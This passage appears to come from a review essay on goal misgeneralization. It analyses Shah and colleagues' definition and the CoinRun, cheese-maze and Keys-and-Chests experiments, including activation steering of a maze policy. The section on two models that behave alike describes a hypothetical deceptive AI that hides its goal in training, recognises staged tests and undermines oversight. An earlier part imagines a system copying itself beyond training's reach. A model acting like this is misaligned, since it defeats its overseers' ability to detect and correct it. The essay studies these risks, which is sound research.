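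One of the post's authors conceded to a commenter that when the team put language models in odd situations, the models still looked competent in some ways, but the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. For example, the team had guessed that a model accustomed to summarizing news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and so invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The author recalled that the model did sometimes make up facts, but the general impression was that it "does weird stuff", and the team left the example out of the paper. The published cases are therefore the ones where attributing a goal worked, which matters when reading them as evidence for the definition.

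### When the agent changes its own surroundings

Shah and colleagues' definition covers Gopher, which a definition tied to a reward function and a separate test environment would exclude. It also covers systems that never stop learning. These systems have no separate test either, and one might hope that continued learning will correct any wrong goal they pick up.

*More examples of goal misgeneralization* gives a counterexample to this hope, *Tree Gridworld*, in which an agent keeps learning while it chops down trees. The best policy is to chop at a rate that lets the trees grow back. The agent instead learns to chop as fast as it can and drives the trees to extinction. It stays in the same environment throughout, but as it gets better at chopping, it leaves almost no trees, a situation it has not learned from.

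In the experiment, the trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. The reader who objected to the other examples considered this a success and thought it was pretty impressive that the agent made the mistake only once. That is a fair description of what happened, but the agent had a second chance only because the researchers built a world in which trees return. If the rules had been slightly different, it would have had no trees left to learn from.

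More generally, the post argues that whenever a system acts, we can treat everything it has experienced so far as training and the present moment as the test. A wrong goal could then lead to an action that ends the learning, and the post gives the example of a system that copies itself to a server where training no longer reaches it. Tree Gridworld is a very mild version of this, because the agent does nothing to its own learning process, but it shows that an agent that keeps learning can still make a mistake that can't be undone.

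### The wolf detector

The definition is so general that it covers systems few people would credit with goals. Suppose that in a classifier's training photographs every wolf stands in snow and every dog stands on grass. The classifier learns to detect snow, so it labels a wolf on grass "dog". Its behavior is consistent with the goal of detecting snow but not with the intended goal of detecting wolves. If a modest number of new photographs would teach it to tell wolves from dogs, it is also capable of the intended goal, and so it counts as a case of goal misgeneralization.

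Machine learning researchers already called this *shortcut learning*, and saying that the classifier "has the goal of detecting snow" adds little to saying that it responds to snow. The classifier doesn't bring about snow and has no obstacles to overcome. A test that compares describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device could exclude this case, because the rule "if there is snow, say wolf" predicts everything the classifier does. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a goal to explain behavior better than such a rule does.

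Langosco and colleagues stay with reinforcement learning because they find it difficult to separate failures of capability from failures of goal in *supervised learning*, where a model learns from examples with correct answers. For example, when a tiny change to an image fools a classifier, researchers disagree about whether it lacks a skill or has learned to use features of the image that people don't notice. In reinforcement learning, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see a resemblance to shortcut learning, but their shortcut is a reward function, whereas research on shortcut learning mostly studies shortcuts in the policy.

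A mower that has learned the shortcut "turn left at the fountain" will be lost in a garden without a fountain, while one that has learned to pursue low ground will find it in gardens of all shapes. This difference might matter because the second mower gets more troublesome as it gets more capable. Shah and colleagues could accept this and still defend their definition by arguing that a definition can cover harmless cases as long as it covers the harmful ones. But they can't use the distinction between the two mowers without adding something to the definition, because both mowers perform a task well in some gardens, and the definition requires nothing more.

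The broad usage has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains goal misgeneralization by saying that a model "may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". The wolf detector fits that description, but the passage is about models that acquire goals their developers didn't intend, and its example is a game-playing agent.

### What quick tuning reveals

Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope that somebody will find a better one. An obvious gap is that they don't specify what counts as "quickly". If training a mower from scratch takes a million attempts, most people would accept that a mower that adapts after a hundred already had the skill, but they might disagree if it took 200,000. Shah and colleagues also assume that quick learning reveals an existing skill rather than creating a new one, an issue that came up earlier with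 the terraced gardens.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophical literature on abilities to seek an account that separates *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what the system does on a given occasion. For example, someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery doesn't lose that ability when the light is bad. Shah and colleagues need a distinction like this because a model that is capable of the intended goal but doesn't pursue it has the competence without the performance.

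Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and weights. By this convention, prompting examines the same model under different conditions, while extra training changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, produces another model. The retrained model's success is then only indirect evidence about the original. Shah and colleagues count both prompting and extra training as tuning. Their Gopher example gives more direct evidence than their gridworld examples because it doesn't require changing Gopher's weights.

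Harding and Sharadin also discuss success by coincidence. Suppose Kevin perfectly sorts forgeries from genuine vases, but only by separating battered vases from well-kept ones, and the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. They deny that this is evidence that Kevin can detect forgeries. Shah and colleagues' definition handles this case quite well. It would give Kevin two train goals, detecting forgeries and sorting by condition, and testing him on a battered genuine vase would show which remains a test goal.

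Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed *if it tried*. This is close to the ordinary meaning of ability, but Shah and colleagues could not simply adopt it. They define goals in terms of capabilities, so if capabilities depended on what a model does when it tries, they would first need an account of trying that doesn't mention goals. Their test, whether a model "can be quickly tuned" to do a task, is cruder, but researchers can apply it without deciding what the model is trying to do.

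### Too many goals

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that several goals can be consistent with a model's behavior in one setting. Goal misgeneralization can occur only if this is true of the training setting.

Defining goals as tasks a model performs well causes trouble in the test setting. The mower with the upside-down camera flawlessly performs the task "circle, bump into a chair and stop". If that task counts as a goal, and a little training would teach the mower to cope with inverted images, then all three conditions hold and the capability failure is classified as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues can give such contrived goals little prior weight, but Shah and colleagues offer no formal rule for which tasks qualify as goals.

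In practice, DeepMind's researchers relied on judgment, as they did when they discarded the summaries with invented facts. It is hard to see how they could have avoided this, and the judgment isn't difficult in their best cases. "Follow the partner" is a short description that someone could have written down before the test, and it predicts a long series of moves that no one would expect from a broken agent. A definition that required these three properties would be closer to Dennett's standard and would probably admit the same examples.

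The intended goal can be uncertain too. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would explain in detail how best to rob a grocery store. This looks like a competent model pursuing helpfulness instead of the intended goal, but the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rated answers like this highly. In that case the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay with the ratings. The companion post reports the InstructGPT team's guess that some raters would have scored such answers high and others low.

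The post suggests asking what the raters would have done if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the behavior is goal misgeneralization; otherwise it is *specification gaming*, the exploitation of a badly chosen reward. Nobody can observe the answer after the fact, and the post predicts that such questions will get harder as systems become more complicated. The flight assistant is the opposite extreme, since a reader can check every training choice against every weight.

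### Two models that behave alike in training

Shah and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty themselves. They imagine two very advanced AI systems. A1, the intended model, does what its designers want. A2, the deceptive model, has some other goal and is smart enough to know that it will be penalized for showing it. Both behave the same way during training, so even a specification that rewards only the intended behavior could produce either one. If it produced A2, that system would try to undermine human oversight.

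The argument shows that we can't distinguish the two systems by their training scores, but it doesn't show that A2 is likely. The inductive biases of training might heavily favor one system, and Shah and colleagues say they would welcome research on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. Similarly, both sets of flight weights fit the training data, but we can't infer from that alone how often training would produce the second.

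A2 is also a difficult case for their definition of a goal. Throughout training, A1 and A2 perform the same tasks equally well, and both perform the intended task well. By the behavioral definition, they therefore have the same train goals, including the intended goal. Yet A2 is described as pursuing a different goal from the intended one. Something about how A2 chooses its actions makes it deceptive during training, and the definition deliberately leaves that out.

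A2's other goal will show up as a test goal as soon as A2 is in a position to act on it, but that may be too late for safety. The company can test the mower by building a terrace and watching what happens. The relevant test for A2 is a situation in which it can get away with disobedience, and by assumption A2 can tell that situation from a staged test. More behavioral tests would help only if A2 sometimes mistook one for the other.

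Shah and colleagues therefore suggest two remedies that look beyond behavior, both of which they were working on in October 2022. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs. In *recursive evaluation*, people use AI systems to help them judge what other AI systems do. To tell A1 from A2, an interpretability researcher would have to find a representation inside A2 of its other goal, or of the penalty it expects, and show that this representation affects what A2 does. That would be evidence for a representational claim, and the definition gives no guidance on what such a representation would look like in a network.

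## CoinRun: what ignoring the coin shows

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left end of a level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. The level also ends, without a reward, if the figure touches a hazard or runs out of time. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the far right, in front of a wall.

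Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. Its network was *feedforward*, meaning it turned each image into action probabilities in a single pass, with no memory of earlier images. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. It usually ran or jumped past the coin, avoided the remaining hazards and continued to the end of the level. It sometimes ran into the coin, apparently by accident.

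Shah and colleagues replicated the result at DeepMind and published randomly selected recordings as *CoinRun videos*. Random selection is useful because anyone could find a few convincing clips among thousands of runs. In the recordings, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, and then time runs out with no reward. For comparison, the conference slides of Langosco and colleagues include a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the image contrast.

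A small change to training mostly prevented the failure. Koch and colleagues trained more agents from scratch, placing the coin at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. With 2%, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as it did without random placement. But agents died or got stuck more often, and one reader suggested that these agents had begun to do something more complicated than going right but were not yet good at it.

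Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained only with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level, at any position there, went on to collect coins everywhere, so it seems to have learned something about coins and not just about where they are.

### How many coins an agent hits by accident

An agent that runs through a level will bump into many coins without looking for them. To know whether it ignores the coin, we have to know how many it would collect by accident. Three groups estimated that number in different ways.

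In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent using the method of Koch and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A comparison program that received no input from the screen and chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

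| Study | Agent | Comparison | Result with moved coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | PPO, no memory | Invisible coin | Missed the visible coin somewhat less often |
| Shah and colleagues | A different algorithm (V-MPO), with memory, 10 training runs | Invisible coin | Nearly identical reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Trained by Koch and colleagues' recipe | Random rightward moves | 59.13% against 55.50% |

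With 50,000 test levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The agent may be slightly drawn to coins, or it may run into more of them because it avoids monsters and lava and so survives longer than the random program. Armstrong and colleagues find the second explanation plausible. They also show a run in which the agent keeps jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

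Making the coin invisible is a better comparison, because the agent keeps all its skills but can't see the coin. Shah and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to the reward, which suggests that their agents collected coins only by accident. Their network had a memory, so a lack of memory can't explain why agents ignore coins. Koch and colleagues' agent did slightly better with a visible coin than the baseline predicts, which could mean that it was weakly attracted to coins. Their statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is therefore a little too strong for their own agent, though it fits Shah and colleagues' agents.

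All these figures are averages, which could hide an effect in particular places, such as when the coin lies just above the agent's path. Touching the coin also ends the level, so in more than half of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, the run stopped before anyone could see whether the agent would have gone on to the end. The evidence that it was heading there comes from the levels where it missed the coin.

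The coins collected by accident also make the effect of moving the coin 2% of the time during training more striking. If an agent that always goes right still collects 59% of moved coins, it would lose at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that such a small loss could have gone uncorrected, but training usually produced the better policy.

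### Through the wall

So far, "get to the end of the level" and "move right" describe the agent equally well. Koch, Langosco and their collaborators used a feature of PPO to distinguish between these descriptions. A network trained with PPO outputs both a policy and a *value estimate*, which predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. Both outputs draw on the same lower layers.

The value estimate doesn't choose actions. It helps to train the policy, by providing a prediction to compare with what happened next. In the simplest case the comparison is

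δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimate before an action, V(s′) the estimate after it, r the reward and γ the discount factor, which was 0.999 here. Suppose that the coin is worth 1 and that a jump to the right raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.81. There is no reward yet, so δ is 0.999 × 0.81 − 0.80, or about 0.009. Because this is positive, training makes that jump slightly more likely in that situation. The policy thus learns from the value estimate, but once training is over, nothing keeps the two in agreement.

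In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues computed the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is understandable, because in training the end of the level predicted the reward just as well as the coin did, and a coin takes up only a few pixels. They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they warn that the maps can't rule out some role for the coin.

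They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so the agent should have stopped there or come back if its policy were seeking the highest value estimates. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

Koch and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues "move right" while the value estimate favors being at the wall. They call moving right a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because, in training, it correlated with getting closer to the wall, which in turn correlated with the coin. They point out that a policy could go wrong in the same way even if the value estimate were right about the coin.

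With no exceptions in 114 cases, the agent probably stops at such a wall less than 3% of the time. Its goal is less certain. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it had no chance to learn to stop at the wall. An agent that aimed only to *reach* the wall would have succeeded on arrival and might do anything afterwards. The test is therefore better evidence against "stay at the wall" than against "reach the wall". It still favors "move right", which predicts the whole run, whereas "reach the wall" predicts only the first part.

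The disagreement also shows that looking for an explicit score can mislead anyone trying to find an agent's objective. The value estimate is a single number inside the network that rates situations as better or worse, so it looks like what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an objective function. But the policy doesn't use it to choose moves. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the value estimate would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stay at the wall.

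### A network that seemed to value coins

Earlier work had found signs that CoinRun agents do respond to coins. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a feedforward network on an older version of the game for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Koch and colleagues trained theirs. The network failed only about one level in 200.

They then searched one of its middle layers for combinations of units that respond to the same kind of object, and found combinations for saws, enemies, platform edges and coins. They used *attribution* to estimate how much each combination's activity raised or lowered an output. Coins appeared to raise the value estimate. In one case, the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

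This seems to contradict the test on 950 images, but Hilton and colleagues studied only ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end. In those levels, units that respond only to a coin in front of a wall look the same as units that respond to any coin. The shape the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall.

Koch, Langosco and their collaborators ran the published 2020 network on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coin as their own agent did. When they repeated the attribution on those levels, the coin mostly no longer raised the value estimate, and coins now appeared in several combinations of units, mixed with saws or colored ground. They found this hard to interpret. A commenter pointed out that they had searched for new combinations in the new levels, which also came from a slightly different version of the game. The commenter said they could therefore have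 missed a coin detector that was still there but had a weaker effect.

Hilton and colleagues have much better evidence about hazards. They edited the network's weights by hand to make it blind to saws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. This supports the claim that what seemed to be a saw detector did represent saws. Making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the edit only partly blinded the agent, and the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. Hilton and colleagues describe no similar edit for coins. If they had removed the coin detector and the agent had played as before, they might have discovered in 2020 that it didn't need to see coins.

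*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence about the coin. In its experiment, an ordinary CoinRun agent could ask a second agent, trained with moved coins, to choose its next action.

The ordinary agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed that it was unsure, which happened mostly at the right wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may realize at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended there, so the network had no training in what to do at a wall without a coin.

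To see how much the timing of help requests could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the second agent should take over. The helper that saw the game image called for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper saw only the activity in the ordinary agent's second-to-last layer, and it called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges. The researchers take this to suggest that the ordinary agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

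That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from a single layer. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so the second helper could do very well without learning to use a faint coin signal, even if one existed. The coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found was also in an earlier layer of a different network. Perhaps a CoinRun network detects coins in an early layer and loses the information before it chooses an action. Probes trained on each layer could test this.

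### What follows about the agent's goal

These experiments support the behavioral claim that, in levels from CoinRun's generator, an agent trained with the coin always at the end will usually go right and avoid hazards, wherever the coin is, until it dies, touches the coin by accident or reaches the end. The result holds for two training algorithms, for networks with and without memory, and for training sets of 100,000 and of almost 100 million levels.

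These tests cover a narrow range of levels, though. All four groups that moved the coin kept the start of the level on the left and the end on the right. In a mirror-image level, an agent that heads for the end should run left, while an agent that moves right should stay against the edge where it started. Of these tests, only the permeable wall changed anything about the end of the level.

The experiments give little evidence about what represents the goal inside the network. The value estimate responds to the end of the level, but the agent runs past the place where the estimate is highest. Nobody has found a part of the network that represents a destination and shown that changing it sends the agent elsewhere. If the policy's rule is simply to move right, the network may not represent a destination at all.

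The CoinRun experiments don't show whether the agent uses search. None of the groups looked for candidate plans or for scores attached to them, and the agent's behavior in these levels gives no sign that it compares routes. But the feedforward design doesn't rule out search, since a network could compare a few options within a single pass.

### Could the agent have fetched the coin?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the agent has the wrong goal. In training, running right was enough to get the coin, so the network never had to locate a coin, climb to it or turn back for it, and perhaps never learned how. If so, the agent ignores coins because it lacks a skill, and CoinRun is an example of capability failure.

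Koch and colleagues say that the agent kept its skills and used them to head for the end of the level. They admit that expecting an agent to pick out the coin may seem unreasonable when training gave it no way to tell the coin from the end of the level, but they think this is what makes the problem hard.

Their answer rebuts the claim that the agent simply broke down in the new levels. It doesn't fully answer a skeptic who agrees that the agent can run and jump and doubts only that it can fetch the coin, because everything the agent did fits both their description and the skeptic's.

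One could settle this by testing DeepMind's condition of quick tuning. The test would continue training an agent that runs past coins, this time on levels with moved coins, and compare its training time with that of a new network. Shah and colleagues did not report this test for CoinRun. Like Koch and colleagues, they trained separate agents for each range of coin positions. At least one researcher has proposed retraining a right-running agent and examining how its network changes, but nobody seems to have published the result.

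Armstrong and colleagues came closest, with a proprietary method called ACE. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. ACE compared images from those levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. With the coin version selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the reward, and then collected 71.70% of moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%.

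A hundred thousand steps is one two-thousandth of the original training, so the improvement from 59.13% to 71.70% suggests that the agent already had much of what it needed. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it is unclear whether that counts as doing the task well. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't report how a new network does after the same 100,000 steps. That comparison matters because a network that had learned only to move and jump right would already collect about 55% of the coins.

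Retraining may also leave the old behavior in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents in small mazes, first to reach an object with one shape and color and then to reach a second object. When they later offered the agents pairs of objects, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features the second object didn't have. A retrained CoinRun agent might collect every coin it sees and still run right whenever it sees none. Their experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent can change its goal, because both stages lasted 3 million steps.

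A skeptic could still question even a clear result in CoinRun. Much of the original training presumably goes into learning to jump and dodge, which the right-running agent can already do. The agent would therefore almost certainly learn to fetch coins faster than a new network, even if it had to learn from scratch what a coin looks like. It would then pass DeepMind's test without having had any coin-seeking skill beforehand.

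A more informative test would train two copies of the same agent, one to fetch moved coins and the other to fetch an object it had never seen, such as a gem. If the first copy learned much faster, the agent must already have had some ability to recognize and approach coins. If both took equally long, the skeptic would be right that the agent lacked this skill. Koch and colleagues could still reply that the agent used the skills it did have to go somewhere its designers never wanted, which is their main reason for treating such failures separately.

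### A goal or a tendency to move right

Koch and colleagues classify CoinRun as an example of an *action space proxy*, meaning that the agent substituted a pattern in its own actions for something it could have identified in the image. They suspect that training favored moving as far right as possible because this policy is simple to describe in terms of actions.

That description could refer to a goal or to a tendency. Suppose a high barrier blocks the way, and the only route around it begins with a long walk to the left. An agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would take the detour if it could find it, while an agent with a tendency to move right would keep jumping at the barrier. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent's behavior in them gives little evidence of whether it has the goal or the tendency.

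The agents' behavior is more varied than holding down one button. In one of Hilton and colleagues' examples, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent gets stuck at the left of a level and never goes near a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to a nearby coin. But a tendency to move right, combined with learned reactions to hazards, would explain these cases too, as well as why the agent runs through a permeable wall and jumps endlessly against a solid one.

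By Dennett's standard, a goal should help us predict what the agent does better than a simple rule would. In CoinRun, the rule "go right, and jump or wait at hazards" seems to predict about as much as any goal does. The comparison between agents and devices might well favor the device, if the device could observe what lies just ahead. By DeepMind's definition, however, reaching the right end is a test goal, because the agent does it well. For these levels, "a tendency to move right, with good skills for avoiding hazards" is the description that assumes least.

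Whether the agent has a goal or only a tendency to move right matters for the argument that goal misgeneralization gets worse as agents become more capable. If its goal is to get as far right as possible, better planning would help it find routes it now misses. If it only tends to move right, it has no goal to plan for, and better reactions would only help it survive longer on the way. The cheese maze from the same project is a better test for a goal, because the route to the upper right corner often leads left or down.

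## The maze experiments: corner, cheese and color

For the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game that generates a new maze for every run and puts a piece of cheese at a random spot. In their version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they then put the cheese at random spots, the agent, shown as a mouse, ignored it and went to the corner.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. At a junction, a reflex that responds only to nearby walls can't distinguish the branch that leads to the corner. Someone who thinks the mouse is going to the corner can predict the turn at every junction, even in a new maze. These are the added predictions that Dennett asked for, so the behavioral claim is stronger here than in CoinRun.

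### A wider region for the cheese

If the cheese is always on the same square, the mouse never has to look for it. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in the upper right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

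This result is less surprising given the mistakes that the wider region penalizes. A mouse that walks to the exact corner and stays there now usually misses the cheese, so it has to learn to approach cheese. Going to the upper right first still barely hurts its performance, because the cheese is always nearby. Training with a region of 5 by 5 squares therefore rewards both heading for the upper right and turning toward the cheese once it is close. Training doesn't determine which habit prevails when the cheese is elsewhere in the maze.

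### What one mouse does at a fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these trained networks in detail. The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained with the cheese in a 5 by 5 region. In some new mazes the mouse walked past the cheese to the upper right, and in others it went to the cheese.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers looked at *decision squares*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate and the mouse has to choose. They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They then discarded every maze without a decision square, for instance because the cheese lay on the way to the corner, and every maze with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region from training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

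The success rate across all mazes was probably higher than this figure, because in many of the discarded mazes a mouse on its way to the corner would have run into the cheese anyway. In some of the other 28.6% of mazes, the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The figure also applies to only one network. The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the upper right at all, so "its goal is the corner" remains a fair description of the mouse in the original experiment.

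For the mouse trained on the 5 by 5 region, that description is wrong in most of the mazes that test it. Some of the 71.4% may be accidents, as in CoinRun, because the policy samples its moves from its action probabilities and can wander. But accidents should be rarer here, because the mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. They used *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability:

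ln( P(cheese) / P(no cheese) ) = a + b₁ · (distance from cheese to corner) + b₂ · (steps from decision square to cheese) + b₃ · (distance from decision square to cheese)

The two distances are measured in a straight line, while the steps are counted along the corridors. All three weights were negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is far from the corner or far from the decision square. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and used them to make predictions for the rest.

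| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Distance from decision square to corner | 71.2% |
| Distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Steps and distance from decision square to cheese | 75.9% |
| All three features in the formula | 82.4% |

Predictions based on all three features make almost two fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that being visually close to cheese activates the pursuit of cheese.

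The second part of that conclusion has less support. It rests on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which should not matter if the mouse's choice depends only on how far it has to walk. Removing this feature lowers the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. The researchers ran the same regression on the networks trained with regions of size 3 to 15. The weight on this distance was zero for three of the thirteen networks and had the opposite sign for a fourth. In their appendix, they say they are confident that the number of steps influences the mouse's choice but are more cautious about the straight-line distance.

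### One label or several

The finding also challenges how researchers had described these agents. Langosco and colleagues summed up the maze result as a proxy objective, "move to the upper right corner", that the agent kept pursuing as the region grew. For a mouse trained on a medium-sized region, that label covers at least two *context-dependent heuristics*, learned tendencies that are active only in some situations. One moves the mouse toward the upper right, and the other toward cheese that is close enough. "Corner" is also approximate, because the mouse stops short of it in some mazes.

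A formal method can also hide the mixture. Suppose an observer considers only two candidate goals, cheese and corner, and assumes that a mouse with either goal takes the matching branch at 90% of decision squares. In 100 mazes, the mouse takes the branch toward the cheese 71 times and the branch toward the corner 29 times. Each choice of the cheese branch multiplies the odds in favor of cheese by 9, and each choice of the corner branch divides them by 9, so the final odds are 9^(71−29), or about 10^40 to 1. The observer would be practically certain that the mouse has the intended objective, although it goes toward the corner in more than a quarter of the mazes. The error comes from assuming that the mouse has the same goal in every maze.

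Defenders of behavioral definitions can fairly reply that those definitions don't require a single goal. Shah and colleagues define a test goal relative to a setting, so the mouse can have one test goal in mazes where the cheese is close by and another where it is far away. Langosco and colleagues infer a behavioral objective from particular trajectories, and trajectories from different kinds of mazes can support different objectives.

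This reply works only if the observer says in advance which goal goes with which kind of maze. If the observer may choose a new goal for every maze after watching the mouse, the goals no longer predict anything, and attributing them to the mouse is no more justified than attributing them to Dennett's lectern. Mini and colleagues' regression does specify this in advance, and its predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. They got this result by watching the mouse, before looking inside the network. Their criticism therefore counts against using one label for all situations, but it doesn't show that studying behavior is the wrong way to identify goals.

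The mouse could still have a single goal that gives some weight to cheese and some to the corner, and choose whichever is better overall. In that case, the distances to both the cheese and the corner should affect its choice. The distance from the decision square to the corner was useless as a predictor on its own, which is some evidence for two separate habits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the distance might matter in combination with other features.

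In *Keys and Chests*, only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys in the test were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the upper right of the screen. The researchers' original label, collecting keys "while sometimes visiting chests", already mixed two behaviors and didn't specify when the agent visits a chest. One reader suggested "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" instead, which is more specific and would be easier to refute. Nobody has studied this agent the way Mini and colleagues studied the mouse.

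### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maze network is *convolutional*, meaning it processes the picture as a stack of grids called *channels*. Each number in a channel depends mainly on one patch of the picture. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels by eye while moving the cheese, and found eleven in which high values appeared wherever the cheese was.

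A network can carry information without using it, so they tested whether these channels affect what the mouse does. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels encode the position of the cheese, the replacement should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved when it is not.

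Across 200 mazes, replacing the values changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they were the same. Since the second figure isn't zero, the channels also carry a little information about other things. The first figure should be below 100% even if the channels work as the researchers think, because the new position may lie along the same branch or be too far away for the mouse to go after. The mouse tended to walk to where the cheese was in the maze that supplied the values if that position was near the upper right, and to ignore remote positions, just as it ignores real cheese there.

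A second measurement gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese position matters for the eleven channels and not for the others, as expected, but the difference is small. Mini and colleagues admit that it is smaller than it should be if the channels only tracked cheese. They note that an average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few decisive ones. Most squares in a maze have only one sensible way to go, so averaging over all squares would make even a large effect at the forks look small.

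### Steering the mouse with one number

The researchers also edited the channels directly, without retraining the network. They changed one number out of 32,768, choosing a position in channel 55, one of the eleven, that corresponded to a square of the maze and setting the value there to +5.5. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The control was only partial. It worked best for squares close to the route from the mouse's starting point to the upper right, and it became less reliable further away. To measure it, the researchers took the probability of each correct step on the direct route to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

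(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all targets, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These are not success rates for whole routes. If every step of a ten-step route has a probability of 0.647, the mouse completes the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, though it may still arrive after detours. At 0.695 per step, it completes the route without a wrong move 2.6% of the time.

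Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also use the cheese's position in ways the researchers did not find.

They also tried a broader edit. They recorded the activity at the same layer in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a *cheese vector*. Subtracting the vector while the mouse was moving made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese at decision squares, and it often behaved exactly as if the cheese were invisible. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Adding the vector didn't change how often the mouse went for the cheese.

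If the vector represented how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese, adding it should have increased that attraction. The results make more sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a certain spot, which is information the network already has once it has detected the cheese. In Dennett's terms, the researchers seem to have changed what the mouse believes about where the cheese is, not how much it wants the cheese.

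### A target without a demonstrated search

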